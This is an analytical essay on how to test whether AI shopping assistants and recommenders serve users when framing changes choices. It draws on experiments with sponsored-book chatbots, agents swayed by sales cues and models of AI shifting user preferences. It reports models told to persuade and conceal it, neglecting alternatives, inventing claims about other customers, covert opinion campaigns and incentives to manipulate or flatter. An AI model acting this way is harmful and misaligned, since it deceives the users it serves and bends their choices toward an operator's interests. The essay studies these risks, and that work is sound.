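Plain language seems to help, since more people choose the cost-effective plan in both cases. It can help when one plan is simply worse. Caplin and Martin cite an experiment by Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor in which a plain-language description cut the share of people choosing clearly inferior plans from 48% to 18%. But better access to doctors is a reason to pay for the Premium plan, and most people who see the normal description choose Premium when the access is better.

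In this example, people who read the plain-language description respond much less to the difference in access. Under the normal description, the two plans offer the same access in 80% of the cases where people choose Value. Under the plain-language description, this is true in only 56% of such cases, so people often choose Value when they could have had better access to doctors.

Adding noise to the choices made under the normal description can reproduce the plain-language results. If about 63% of the people who chose Premium and 3% of those who chose Value are picked at random and moved to the other plan, the shares become exactly 90% and 70%. If people were choosing as well as they could with the information they had, moving them at random can't make them better off on average. The normal description is therefore at least as good as the plain-language one for any preferences that could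 explain the choices, so the analyst doesn't have to decide how much access to doctors is worth.

Caplin and Martin simulated data sets for this two-plan setting to see how often such a ranking is possible. About half were consistent with some set of preferences, and about two-thirds of those allowed one frame to be ranked above the other.

The same approach could show that a pitch is uninformative even though P* can't rank it. Suppose C includes the user's favourite sports channel at some addresses but not at others. If users who hear the pitch buy C equally often at both kinds of address, while users who see prices first buy it mainly where the channel is included, the pitch conveys less of what matters to them than seeing prices first does. The analyst can then fault the pitch without judging whether C is better than A.

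This requires the analyst to know which addresses get the channel. It also requires users to update their beliefs correctly and to want the same things in both frames, so the method doesn't apply to a pitch that makes users care more about television without informing them. The framework also doesn't cover an assistant that makes the pitch only at addresses where C includes the channel, because the pitch would then be a clue. Ranking frames by people's average outcomes is a value judgment. When the data pool many users, a frame can rank as better even though it leaves some of them with a worse plan.

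### Weighing the frames

None of these methods is much use if the analyst knows only that the user chooses A in one frame and B in the other, and has no convincing model of why. Naik and Reck treat this as a decision under uncertainty, in which one of the frames is accurate and the analyst has to recommend something without knowing which one it is.

If the analyst can give each frame θ a weight ψ(θ), with the weights adding up to 1, Naik and Reck show that standard assumptions about rational choice under risk lead to a weighted average:

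w(x) = Σ ψ(θ)·u(x, θ),

where u(x, θ) is how good x is for the user if θ is the accurate frame. Suppose the two broadband plans have these invented utilities:

| Frame | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1: price first | 8 | 4 |
| 2: speed first | 5 | 10 |

With equal weights, Plan A scores 6.5 and Plan B scores 7, so the analyst recommends Plan B. Plan A scores higher only if the price-first frame's weight is above 5/9, or about 56%.

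The weights can be the analyst's estimate of the probability that each frame is accurate. They can also express a moral view about which of the user's perspectives deserves more respect. In some models, they can represent a bias that is only partly a mistake, as when leaving a default may take real effort but the person exaggerates it. Economists have tried to estimate such weights by studying experts, or by asking people whether they want to be nudged. Naik and Reck argue that all such methods rely on value judgments that data can't test.

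The scores need a justification too. The user's choices show that A beats B in the price-first frame, but they don't show by how much, or whether a point in one frame is worth the same as a point in the other. If we halve both scores in the speed-first frame, every choice stays the same, but with equal weights A now wins by 5.25 to 4.5. Economists face the same difficulty when they compare one person's gain with another's loss.

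Measuring everything in money is a common solution. Naik and Reck show that it works if there is some starting point at which the user is equally well off in every frame and extra money is worth the same in every frame. The second condition is doubtful for broadband, because a page that leads with price may make each pound seem more important.

### Planning for the worst case

An analyst may also be unable to settle on a single set of weights. For this case, Naik and Reck adapt a theory of ambiguity aversion, which describes people who prefer to hedge when they don't know the odds. The analyst lists all the weights that seem plausible, scores each plan using the weights that are worst for it, and recommends the plan with the best of these scores:

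w(x) = min over plausible ψ of Σ ψ(θ)·u(x, θ).

In the broadband example, the recommendation depends on how wide the plausible range is:

| Plausible weight on the price-first frame | Worst score for A | Worst score for B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 6.5 | 7.0 | B |
| 40% to 60% | 6.2 | 6.4 | B |
| 30% to 70% | 5.9 | 5.8 | A |
| 0% to 100% | 5.0 | 4.0 | A |

Plan B is excellent if speed matters and poor if it doesn't, while Plan A is acceptable either way. The less the analyst assumes about the frames, the better A looks. The rule in the last row compares each plan's score in its worst frame.

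An analyst with definite weights can also be cautious by counting large gains for less than equally large losses. With equal weights, averaging the logarithms of the scores ties A and B exactly, and any stronger aversion to disagreement between the frames favours A. In each case, the analyst must make a new value judgment about how much of the user's possible gain to give up for protection against a bad result. A user happy to gamble on B may resent an adviser who plays safe on their behalf.

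Naik and Reck show how this affects the choice of a default when opting out takes effort and nobody knows whether that effort should count towards welfare. If an adviser knows which option the person would choose, making it the default is best whatever the weights, because the person gets that option without any effort. If the adviser doesn't know, it could preselect either the option that is best on average or one so unsuitable that people have to choose for themselves. The second is better only if their effort counts for little. In the case they work out, the worst-case rule therefore favours the option that is best on average unless the adviser is confident that the effort hardly matters.

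Both rules satisfy dominance. If C scores 3 in the price-first frame and 2 in the speed-first frame, it loses to A and B whatever weights the analyst gives those frames. But the result may change if the analyst also gives weight to the pitch. Suppose A scores 7 under the pitch, B scores 5 and C scores 12. If all three frames get equal weight, A still wins, averaging 6.7 against 6.3 for B and 5.7 for C. If the operator makes the pitch more enthusiastic, so that C seems worth 17, C's average rises to 7.3 and C wins.

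This kind of exaggeration doesn't work under the worst-case rule, because C still scores only 2 in the speed-first frame. But the operator can get C recommended by making the alternatives look worse. If the pitch makes A seem worth 1.5 and B worth 1, both have worst scores below 2, so the rule recommends C.

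## Testing a recommender that controls the frames

The methods for resolving conflicting choices take the frames as given, but the assistant's operator decides which frames users see. The operator can therefore change the result of the dominance test in two ways, even if every choice in the data is real.

### Withholding frames and adding them

P* ranks A above B if the broadband assistant always leads with price, and B above A if it always leads with speed. An operator that would rather sell A than B can therefore get the ranking it wants by never leading with speed. It can even add the pitch for C as corroboration, because the user also chooses A over B under that pitch. The analyst then sees the same choice under two very different presentations, both picked by the operator.

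Adding a frame can erase a ranking. Once the analyst counts the pitch alongside the price-first and speed-first frames, the verdict against C disappears.

Withholding is the easier problem to fix, because an outsider can show users the missing frame, and a single choice of B over A then removes the false ranking. But no additional frame can restore a ranking that a choice has removed, so the analyst can restore the verdict against C only by justifying why the pitch should be excluded.

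### How far an assistant can steer purchases

The best evidence so far comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 and gave them that book for taking part. Participants used either a search page or a chat assistant that ran on one of five leading models of early 2026. A randomly chosen fifth of the books they saw were "sponsored".

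| Presentation | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column shows what share of the books a participant named as promoted were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed no bias score zero.

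Because sponsorship was random, the sponsored books were no better on average than the others. Putting them first in the chat made little difference to how often users chose them. Telling the model to promote them raised the share of users who chose one by 34 percentage points, so at least 34% of users would choose a sponsored book in one of these two frames and an unsponsored one in the other. The results did not differ significantly among the five models.

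The models did much of their persuading by neglecting the other books. Their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, and they added caveats to unsponsored books far more often. Sponsored books did best in conversations where the model hedged about the alternatives or described them flatly. The models chose these tactics themselves, so the pattern may partly reflect which users they were talking to. But it suggests that a tester who checks only what the assistant says about C could miss most of what it does to promote C.

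Only 22.3% of people who heard the open pitch reported any bias, although they were usually right about which books the model had promoted. The warning and labels roughly doubled detection accuracy but lowered sponsored choices by only 5.7 points, which is not statistically significant. This comparison is weaker than the others because the labels were tested in a second experiment about two weeks later, so people were not randomly assigned to see them. Still, more than half of the people who were warned and saw the labels chose a sponsored book.

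Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a choice between keeping the book and taking $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between conditions, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuasion created genuine conviction. But the offer can't show whether the persuasion left people with a worse book, because it compares the book with a dollar and not with the book they would otherwise have picked. If the pitch moved someone from a book worth $5 to them to one worth $2, they would turn down the dollar for either book.

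After participants learned which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about, they could choose again between book and cash. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion conditions, by 3.2 points in the chat without persuasion, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points on the search page. Only about a third had first kept the book, so a 5-point drop is roughly one in seven of them. People had more information when they made the later choice, but it may not be more accurate. They had also just heard that the study was about manipulation, and some may have given up a book they liked out of annoyance.

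### What consistent choosers reveal about the books

Salvi and colleagues' first experiment also contains what one needs for Goldin and Reck's consistent-chooser calculation, though they don't make it themselves. The neutral chat is the frame that discourages sponsored books, and the open pitch is the one that encourages them:

share of people who are consistent = 26.8% + (100% − 61.2%) = 65.6%

share of consistent people who prefer a sponsored book = 26.8/65.6 = 41%.

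The calculation needs the same four assumptions as in the privacy example, and random assignment guarantees only that the two groups are comparable.

Such an estimate normally can't be checked, but this one can because sponsorship was random. Whatever people's tastes, about 20% of them should have had a sponsored book as their favourite among those they saw. The estimate for consistent choosers is twice that.

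One reason is that the pitch affects who counts as consistent. Everyone who switches because of the pitch would otherwise have taken an unsponsored book. Removing these people from the consistent group leaves a larger share who take sponsored books, so the consistent choosers are not representative of everyone else.

The bounds for the whole population also fail. They put the share who prefer a sponsored book between 26.8% and 61.2%, which excludes 20%. The carousel probably caused this, because it showed sponsored books first in both conditions. Some people probably took a book because it came first and would have done so with or without the pitch, so the calculation counts the effect of position as a preference. In a real shop, where sponsorship isn't random, 41% would have looked plausible. A tester who compares only the operator's own frames can't detect a bias that all those frames share.

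### Steering that leaves users satisfied

A much shorter message can also change what people choose. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) had 529 people pick one of four instant coffees or one of four Vienna hotels. All four options matched the person's most important stated preferences equally well, and two had an environmental claim, such as recyclable packaging or a Green Key certificate. An AI model wrote a two-sentence explanation for each option.

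When the explanations left out the environment, 51% of people chose one of the greener options. When the explanations named the packaging or certificate plainly, 54% did. The share rose to 69% when they described a benefit, such as preserving the planet for future generations, and to 67% when they mentioned that other customers had chosen the option for this reason. Average satisfaction with the choice was nearly the same in all four groups, between 5.78 and 5.93 out of 7.

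The plain sentence and the one about benefits are based on the same certificate, so the gap between 54% and 69% looks like an effect of framing. Some of the gap could still come from information, since a traveller who has never heard of Green Key learns something from an explanation of it. The model had no basis for its sentences about what other customers had done, because the prompt gave it the person's preferences and the item's attributes but no sales or booking data.

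Many people would welcome this kind of steering, but an operator could also use it to promote plan C, and a satisfaction survey would not reveal that.

Checking only whether the final recommendation fits the conversation can also miss harm to the user. In Li's test of slanted questions, where the assistant asks only about the sponsored product's strength, the slant left the simulated user worse off in 12 of 40 cases and better off in none. An AI judge reviewed 20 of these conversations and found the recommendation consistent with the visible evidence every time, including five in which the user had lost a noticeable amount of utility. The judge failed all 20 conversations when it assessed whether the assistant's question covered the real trade-off. Adding a neutral question removed almost all of the loss.

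All of Li's product categories follow the same template of two products and three features, so we can't tell from the test how often such an audit would fail. Even so, a tester should examine the whole conversation, starting with the first question.

### A correct shortlist that leaves a user worse off

A recommender can do harm even if it ranks every product correctly and has no sponsor. In the model by Guo and colleagues, a shopper comparing two products gives full weight to whichever attribute, price or quality, has the larger proportional difference. The other attribute gets a lower weight, set to one half in the example below. The example's figures are invented and are not equilibrium prices from the model.

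A user is shopping for headphones. The premium pair is worth £100 to them, the middle pair £80 and the basic pair £20. Without an assistant, they see only the premium and basic pairs. The assistant can also find the middle pair, and the competition lowers prices a little. It shortlists the two best pairs for this user, the premium and the middle.

| Shopping | Headphones | Worth | Price | Apparent gain | True gain |
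|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | Premium | £100 | £45 | £5 | £55 |
| Without the assistant | Basic | £20 | £6 | £4 | £14 |
| With the assistant | Premium | £100 | £42 | £8 | £58 |
| With the assistant | Middle | £80 | £30 | £10 | £50 |

In both comparisons, the prices differ proportionally more than the quality, so the user counts only half of what each pair is worth, and the apparent gain is that half minus the price. The user buys the premium pair without the assistant, gaining £55, but buys the middle pair with it, gaining £50. The assistant therefore leaves the user £5 worse off, even though the best product is on the shortlist, at the top of the assistant's ranking and £3 cheaper than before.

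An audit of the assistant's ranking would find nothing wrong, because the problem arises when the user compares the two pairs. The dominance test might also miss it, because the middle pair dominates the premium one if the tester only shows this shortlist. No user would choose the premium pair over the middle one unless the tester added a frame that draws attention to quality. Average results can hide the problem too. Guo and colleagues find that when the shop itself stocks only the premium and basic products, the assistant always makes consumers better off in total, even though some of them lose in this way.

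### How an outsider could run the test

An outside tester can avoid many of these problems by controlling the presentation. In the broadband case, the tester would first fix the menu so that every participant can buy A, B or C at the same prices and on the same terms, whatever the assistant mentions. Otherwise, two people would rarely choose from the same set, because a chat assistant's results normally depend on what the user types. Invented provider names, like the invented brands that Halimeh and colleagues used, would prevent loyalty to a particular company from affecting the results.

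Next, the tester writes the frames without the operator's involvement, including a price-first page and a speed-first page that both give the same facts as the pitch. The tester also includes the assistant's own presentation as a condition, recording it from accounts that the operator can't recognise as tests. If an AI model helps to write the frames, the tester should check the texts that participants saw. Halimeh and colleagues had a model from another company check theirs, and two people rechecked a sample. They found that more than 99% of the environmental claims were accurate, but this check didn't cover the claims about other customers, which a tester should also verify.

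Chance then decides which participant sees which frame, so the assistant can't save its pitch for the people most likely to accept it. The order of the plans has to vary as well. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) tested AI shoppers, but its precautions would suit an experiment on people. Each product came first in half of the trials and carried the sales message in half of them. Varying the order prevents position from favouring one product, but a shopper who always takes the first option will then choose each product half the time and appear indifferent. The tester should therefore also look at the results for each order separately.

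The tester should also write pitches for A and B that are as long and enthusiastic as the one for C. If each pitch persuades 60% of its audience to buy the plan it promotes, then accepting a pitch is little evidence of which plan is better. If the pitch for A persuades 90% and the pitch for C only 40%, people are evidently harder to talk into C. P* probably won't rank any of the plans once the tester counts all these pitches, but the comparison still shows how much of C's success comes from the plan and how much from being recommended.

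Just before paying, participants in every frame take a comprehension test of the kind Bernheim proposes, so that the tester can exclude any frame that misleads people. Asking participants whether the assistant seemed biased is a poor substitute, because few participants in Salvi and colleagues' study noticed the bias.

Finally, the tester looks for reversals. If 10% of people choose C on the price-first page and 40% under the pitch, at least 30% would choose differently in the two frames. Equal shares would not prove that the frames have no effect, because as many people might switch away from C as switch to it. Showing both frames to the same people would help, but they may remember their first answer and stick to it. Searching deliberately for reversals would also help, for instance by having an AI model write many pitches for C and keeping the ones that sell it best, which an operator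 could also do.

### Why 300 frames without a reversal are not enough

Suppose that in 300 trials, each with a new user and a randomly chosen frame, nobody takes C when A is available. Does A dominate C? Let p be the probability that a random user takes C in a random frame. The probability of seeing no such choice in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

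The tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that people choose C over A in fewer than about 1% of cases, but dominance requires that they never do. If the true rate were one in a thousand, there would be a 74% chance of seeing no such choice in 300 trials.

The bound also applies only to the collection from which the tester drew the frames. Testing three hundred versions of a price table doesn't measure how users respond to sales pitches. An operator also has no reason to pick frames at random. If it tries thousands of pitches and keeps the most effective, a frame that is very rare in the tester's collection may become the one that every user sees. More trials would lower the bound, to about 0.1% with 3,000, but wouldn't solve this problem. A low rate is useful evidence about ordinary presentations, but it supports a weaker claim than dominance.

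### Letting users choose the algorithm

Regulators could also let users replace the operator's ranking with another. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested whether people can tell which of two algorithms serves them better. In an online experiment, 284 people chose from ranked lists of lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10. Schleef measured each person's attitude to risk beforehand. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by how good they were for that person, and the other also favoured lotteries that cost the platform less. Participants used each algorithm for ten rounds, knowing them only as Algorithm 1 and Algorithm 2.

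The biased ranking cost people an average of $0.57 a round, measured by the guaranteed amount they would have valued as much as the lottery they chose. They did adapt to it, taking the top-ranked lottery 21% of the time, compared with 45% under the better algorithm. For the last ten rounds, they could pay up to $1 to raise their chance of getting a particular algorithm from 50% to 100%. On average they paid $0.14 for the better one, and the amount each person paid was almost unrelated to how much they had gained from it.

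Schleef takes this as a sign that offering a choice of algorithms may not protect consumers, but the experiment's design weakens that evidence. Paying was worthwhile only if the better algorithm was worth over $2 more, and it never was. Someone who cared only about money and judged both algorithms perfectly would therefore have paid nothing, whatever their gain, so their payment would also have been unrelated to their gain. The experiment does show that people were willing to pay a little for the better ranking, for reasons that the measured gains and time savings don't explain.

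Choosing an algorithm would probably be harder on a real platform. Schleef's lotteries differ only in their probabilities, whereas broadband plans differ in many ways, and users don't get ten practice rounds with each assistant. The operator may also design the page on which users pick an algorithm. That page is also a frame, so the operator could use it to promote its own ranking as easily as it can promote plan C.

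### Delegating the choice to an agent

People could let an AI agent compare options for them if the harm comes from how they compare. In Guo and colleagues' model, an agent that chooses according to the user's preferences buys the premium headphones and avoids the £5 loss. At fixed prices, no user does worse with such an agent than without it. But sellers change their prices in response to agents. Shoppers who focus on price force sellers to compete on price, and agents that give quality its full weight reduce that pressure. Some prices can then rise enough to leave consumers as a whole worse off than without AI.

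The model also assumes that framing doesn't affect the agent. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, ran more than 80,000 trials in which agents built on 17 language models compared two products in an online shop and put one in the basket. They also had 30 people choose between the same pairs. A sales message such as "This product is a best seller!" made people about 10 percentage points more likely to choose a product. The effect was 37 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 13 for GPT-5 and close to zero for a few others. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose whichever product it viewed first.

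Some of this sensitivity may be sensible, because a best-seller message or a high rating can be informative. A choice that depends on viewing order is harder to justify. The agents also overreacted to what they knew about the user. When the instructions mentioned a tight budget, price largely decided the choice and ratings hardly mattered. A broadband user who casually mentions wanting to save money could end up with the cheapest plan even if it is far too slow.

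Buecheler and colleagues measured the monetary value of such messages. They showed an agent two closely matched products, added a message to one, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. For headphones, GPT-4o would accept a price about 22% higher when the listing said "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the rival's said "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", even though both state the same return rate. The same wording did not raise the price Llama-3.3-70B would accept.

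Their method also shows why the share of choices at equal prices is a poor measure of influence. GPT-4o chose a product marked "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time when prices were equal, but a price difference of 1.6% cancelled the effect. It chose the product with the positive return-rate message only 72% of the time at equal prices, but cancelling that effect took a far larger price difference. Most of the models in both studies are now old, so current agents may respond differently. Because the models differed from one another, a tester also can't assume that results for one agent apply to another.

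Agents are much easier to test than people. A tester can show the same agent every frame and clear its memory between frames, which is impossible with a human user. Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials, and a search for reversals on that scale could expose many weaknesses before anyone relied on the agent.

### Why consistent recommendations don't prove that the user is served

Suppose an agent passes such a search and recommends the same plans however sellers describe them. If it always ranks C first, then A, then B, its choices satisfy the weak axiom and C dominates the other two plans. But P* then describes the agent's choices, which would look the same whether the agent had learned the user's taste for television or the operator had programmed it to maximise commission.

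*Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) studies what recommendations can reveal about the ranking behind them. In the paper's model, an AI may misread a menu S as I(S), and it recommends the option in I(S) that it ranks highest. For example, an AI asked for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation might understand "economics" so broadly that it picks a paper from a political science journal. The model requires only that adding options to S never removes any from I(S).

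If the AI recommends y from some menu and x from a larger menu that contains the first one, it must rank x above y, because it still had y in view when it picked x. Kops and Tsakas prove that recommendations reveal only these rankings and the ones that follow from them by transitivity. In one of their examples, the user ranks x above y and y above z. The AI's recommendations are consistent in the model's sense, but they reveal only that it ranks x above y. It might rank z first, last or in the middle. An AI's recommendations can therefore all agree with what the user wants even though its ranking differs from the user's, and the difference may appear only when the user asks about a new menu.

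Stricter consistency conditions identify the AI's whole ranking, but they don't guarantee usable advice. In another example, the AI mistakes x for y, y for z, and z for x. It meets the stricter conditions, yet when the user asks it to choose between y and z, it recommends x, which isn't on the menu. A broadband agent with this fault might recommend a plan that isn't available at the user's address.

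The weak axiom rules out that fault when every recommendation comes from the menu, and the tester can then infer the agent's ranking. Kops and Tsakas suggest comparing this ranking with the user's preferences, which their model assumes are known. The broadband user ranks the plans differently in every frame, so the tester has no single user ranking to compare with the agent's.

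## When recommendations change what the user prefers

The broadband user's rankings depend on the frame, but an assistant that talks to the same person every week may eventually bring them into line. Suppose it pitches plan C for six months, from January to July, and the user's rankings change as follows:

| Frame | Ranking in January | Ranking in July |
|---|---|---|
| 1: price first | A, B, C | C, A, B |
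| 2: speed first | B, A, C | C, B, A |
| 3: pitch for C | C, A, B | C, A, B |

In January, A and B dominated C once the analyst left out the pitch. In July, the user picks C first in all three frames, so C dominates A and B whether or not the analyst leaves out the pitch. The recommendation now passes the dominance test because the assistant has changed the user's preferences.

### Why preference change is not another frame

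A frame can change a choice without changing how good the options are. But if the pitches have made the user really like television, C may now be a better plan for them than it was in January, and a comprehension test may show no mistake.

The analyst could treat the date as a frame and count the choices from both months. With price first, the user took A over C in January and C over A in July, so P* wouldn't rank A against C. Counting only July puts C on top, and counting only frames 1 and 2 in January puts it at the bottom. The definition of P* doesn't settle which months to count. Goldin and Reck's example of a person who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer suggests analyzing the months separately, since people can want different things at different times. But sellers don't cause the seasons, whereas a recommender could change what the user prefers in order to sell a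 plan.

The assistant's records may not reveal the change. Standard recommender designs treat viewers' preferences as fixed, as Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*. Such a system would treat the user's growing interest in C as better information about a taste they had all along. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) add a third possibility, that the system has taught its users to behave in ways that suit its objective.

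Even a lasting change in behaviour may not be a change in preferences. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement rose by 14.75%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. They attribute this to the algorithm, which changed its recommendations after the campaign revealed high demand for the promoted content. The users may have wanted the same things throughout. To find out whether the broadband user's preferences have changed, an analyst would have to stop the pitches and offer the same plans on the same pages as in January.

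### A model in which the AI can change the reward

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model the problem formally. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard description of the tasks that AI systems learn. At each step the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the system receives a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change along the way. Their model has five parts:

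- S, the possible states of the outside world.
- Θ, the person's possible "cognitive states". A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A, the actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a, taken in state s with the person in θ, leads to s′ and θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each θ.

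The AI can influence the person because θ′ depends on a. Each reward function can also evaluate events that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state, in the same way that a sober person can have views about what they do when drunk.

Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. In symbols, no policy π maximises

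E_π[Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})]

for all θ in Θ at once.

Their main example is a man called Bob. At each step, an AI can show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a believer or keeps him one, or it can do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. The rewards are:

| Bob's preferences | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| As a believer | −100 | 100 |

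Bob originally prefers never to see this content, even if he becomes a believer, but as a believer he would always want to see it. No policy can satisfy both preferences, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

### Which of Bob's preferences should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could pursue in such a case. The three simplest differ only in when they take Bob's preferences. The table gives the totals over three steps, starting from his original outlook:

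| Preferences that score each step | Always do nothing | Always show the content | Policy selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those Bob has at that step, Σ R_θₜ | 30 | 100 | Show the content |
| His initial ones, Σ R_θ₀ | 30 | −300 | Do nothing |
| His final ones, Σ R_θ_H | 30 | 300 | Show the content |

If we score each step by how Bob feels about it at the time, the first dose of conspiracy content scores -100 and every later dose scores +100. Over two steps, influencing him totals 0 and doing nothing totals 20, so influence comes out ahead only from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise total engagement come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. A broadband assistant trained on monthly satisfaction scores would have a similar incentive. Annoying the user with pitches at first could still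 raise its total score if they ended up as a contented customer of plan C.

Scoring by the user's final preferences gives the AI even more freedom. Influence is worthwhile even over a single step, because Bob scores it at 100 after he becomes a believer, while an uninfluenced Bob scores doing nothing at 10. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the common practice of training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers. The rater judges an answer after it has had its effect, so flattery can raise the rating.

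Initial preferences protect Bob here, but only because he starts as a sceptic. If he had started as a believer, the AI would always show him conspiracy content and win him back whenever he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in". Serving someone's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. The AI encourages him until he becomes one. He hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his original self would have wanted that.

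The first objective has the same problem with units as scores from different frames. If we divide both of the believer's scores by ten, neither version of Bob chooses differently, but showing the content for three steps now totals −80 and doing nothing scores highest.

### Requiring every possible preference to approve

Carroll and colleagues propose an objective of their own, called ParetoUD, that avoids choosing among a person's preferences. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when the reward function R_θ scores every step. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" (the "UD" in the name) if

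EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ,

where π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. Θ contains every cognitive state that the person could reach under some policy, including ones that the chosen policy would never bring about. From the policies that pass, the AI must pick one that is Pareto efficient. This means that no other passing policy does at least as well under every θ and better under at least one.

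ParetoUD is essentially dominance applied to policies, with possible preferences, represented as reward functions, in place of frames. Carroll and colleagues allow ties, and they compare each policy with doing nothing before they compare it with any other.

However, conflicting choices keep plan C from being ruled out under P*, while under ParetoUD, a conflict about whether a policy beats doing nothing rules the policy out. If the user's preferences in January count against the pitches, their enthusiasm in July can't justify them.

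This is also why ParetoUD so often recommends doing nothing. Showing Bob conspiracy content even once is worse by his original preferences than never showing it, so only inaction passes. A more persuasive AI can bring about a wider range of preferences, and a policy fails if it is worse than inaction by any of them.

ParetoUD can still permit a pitch that one set of preferences opposes, because it judges policies as a whole. Suppose the broadband assistant can do nothing, show the total cost of each contract, or pitch C, with these invented rewards per session:

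| User's preferences | Do nothing | Show total costs | Pitch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0 | 3 | −5 |
| July | 0 | 1 | 8 |

Pitching C in every session fails the test, but a mixture of five sessions of cost information and three pitches passes. The mixture totals 0 by the January preferences and 29 by the July ones, and it is Pareto efficient. An operator could therefore offset each pitch with enough useful information. Applying the test to each action separately would prevent this, but it would also lead to even more inaction.

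Someone also has to define what it means for the recommender to do nothing. A user who asks for a broadband plan expects an answer. An alphabetical list, a price table and a random selection would each influence them a little. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline is hard to define in practice. In an example about clickbait, they treat ordinary news as the default and describe that choice as somewhat arbitrary.

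### How far AI systems move opinions

The broadband user's conversion is complete, but researchers have mostly measured modest changes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested 3,160 people who had already used the study's chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's position on universal basic income whenever it could without arousing suspicion. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

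| Persuasion | Shift in opinion index (standard deviations) | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Covert, eight weeks | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| Open, one conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the covert shift in the index is only just significant.

The covert chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. This rarity doesn't fully explain the chatbot's small effect, because the estimated effect on the people it did reach was still only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats had offered few, but their opinions moved no further. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing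 mention is a much weaker treatment than a sustained argument. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

A shopping assistant doesn't have to wait for a chance to raise the subject of broadband, because the user asks about it. The pitch for C is therefore closer to the open conversation than to the covert campaign. Velez and colleagues measured the 21-point shift right after the conversation, so that result doesn't show how long the effect lasts, but another part of their study gives some indication. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

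Feeds can have lasting effects too. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions on policies and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on these opinions. This may be partly because users kept following the activist accounts they had found through the algorithm. Unobserved differences between users who started on different feeds could also have contributed.

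### What opinions show about tastes

An opinion about basic income depends partly on beliefs about what the policy would do, so an argument can change the opinion without changing what the person values. In Bernheim's terms, the argument changes an indirect judgment but not the person's tastes. Answering a survey is also free, while choosing C costs money every month.

Deeper commitments may be harder to change. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on which party people identified with, and according to a University of St.Gallen summary of the study, such identities may take much longer to shift than the several weeks the experiment lasted. These political experiments show that AI systems can change what people think about an issue, but they provide little evidence on whether an assistant can make somebody enjoy television.

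The closest evidence on tastes comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warm and eager for friendship with some people and cold and formal with others. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet people who had used the warm versions ended the month 5.8 points keener to seek AI companionship. In a separate trial, a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later.

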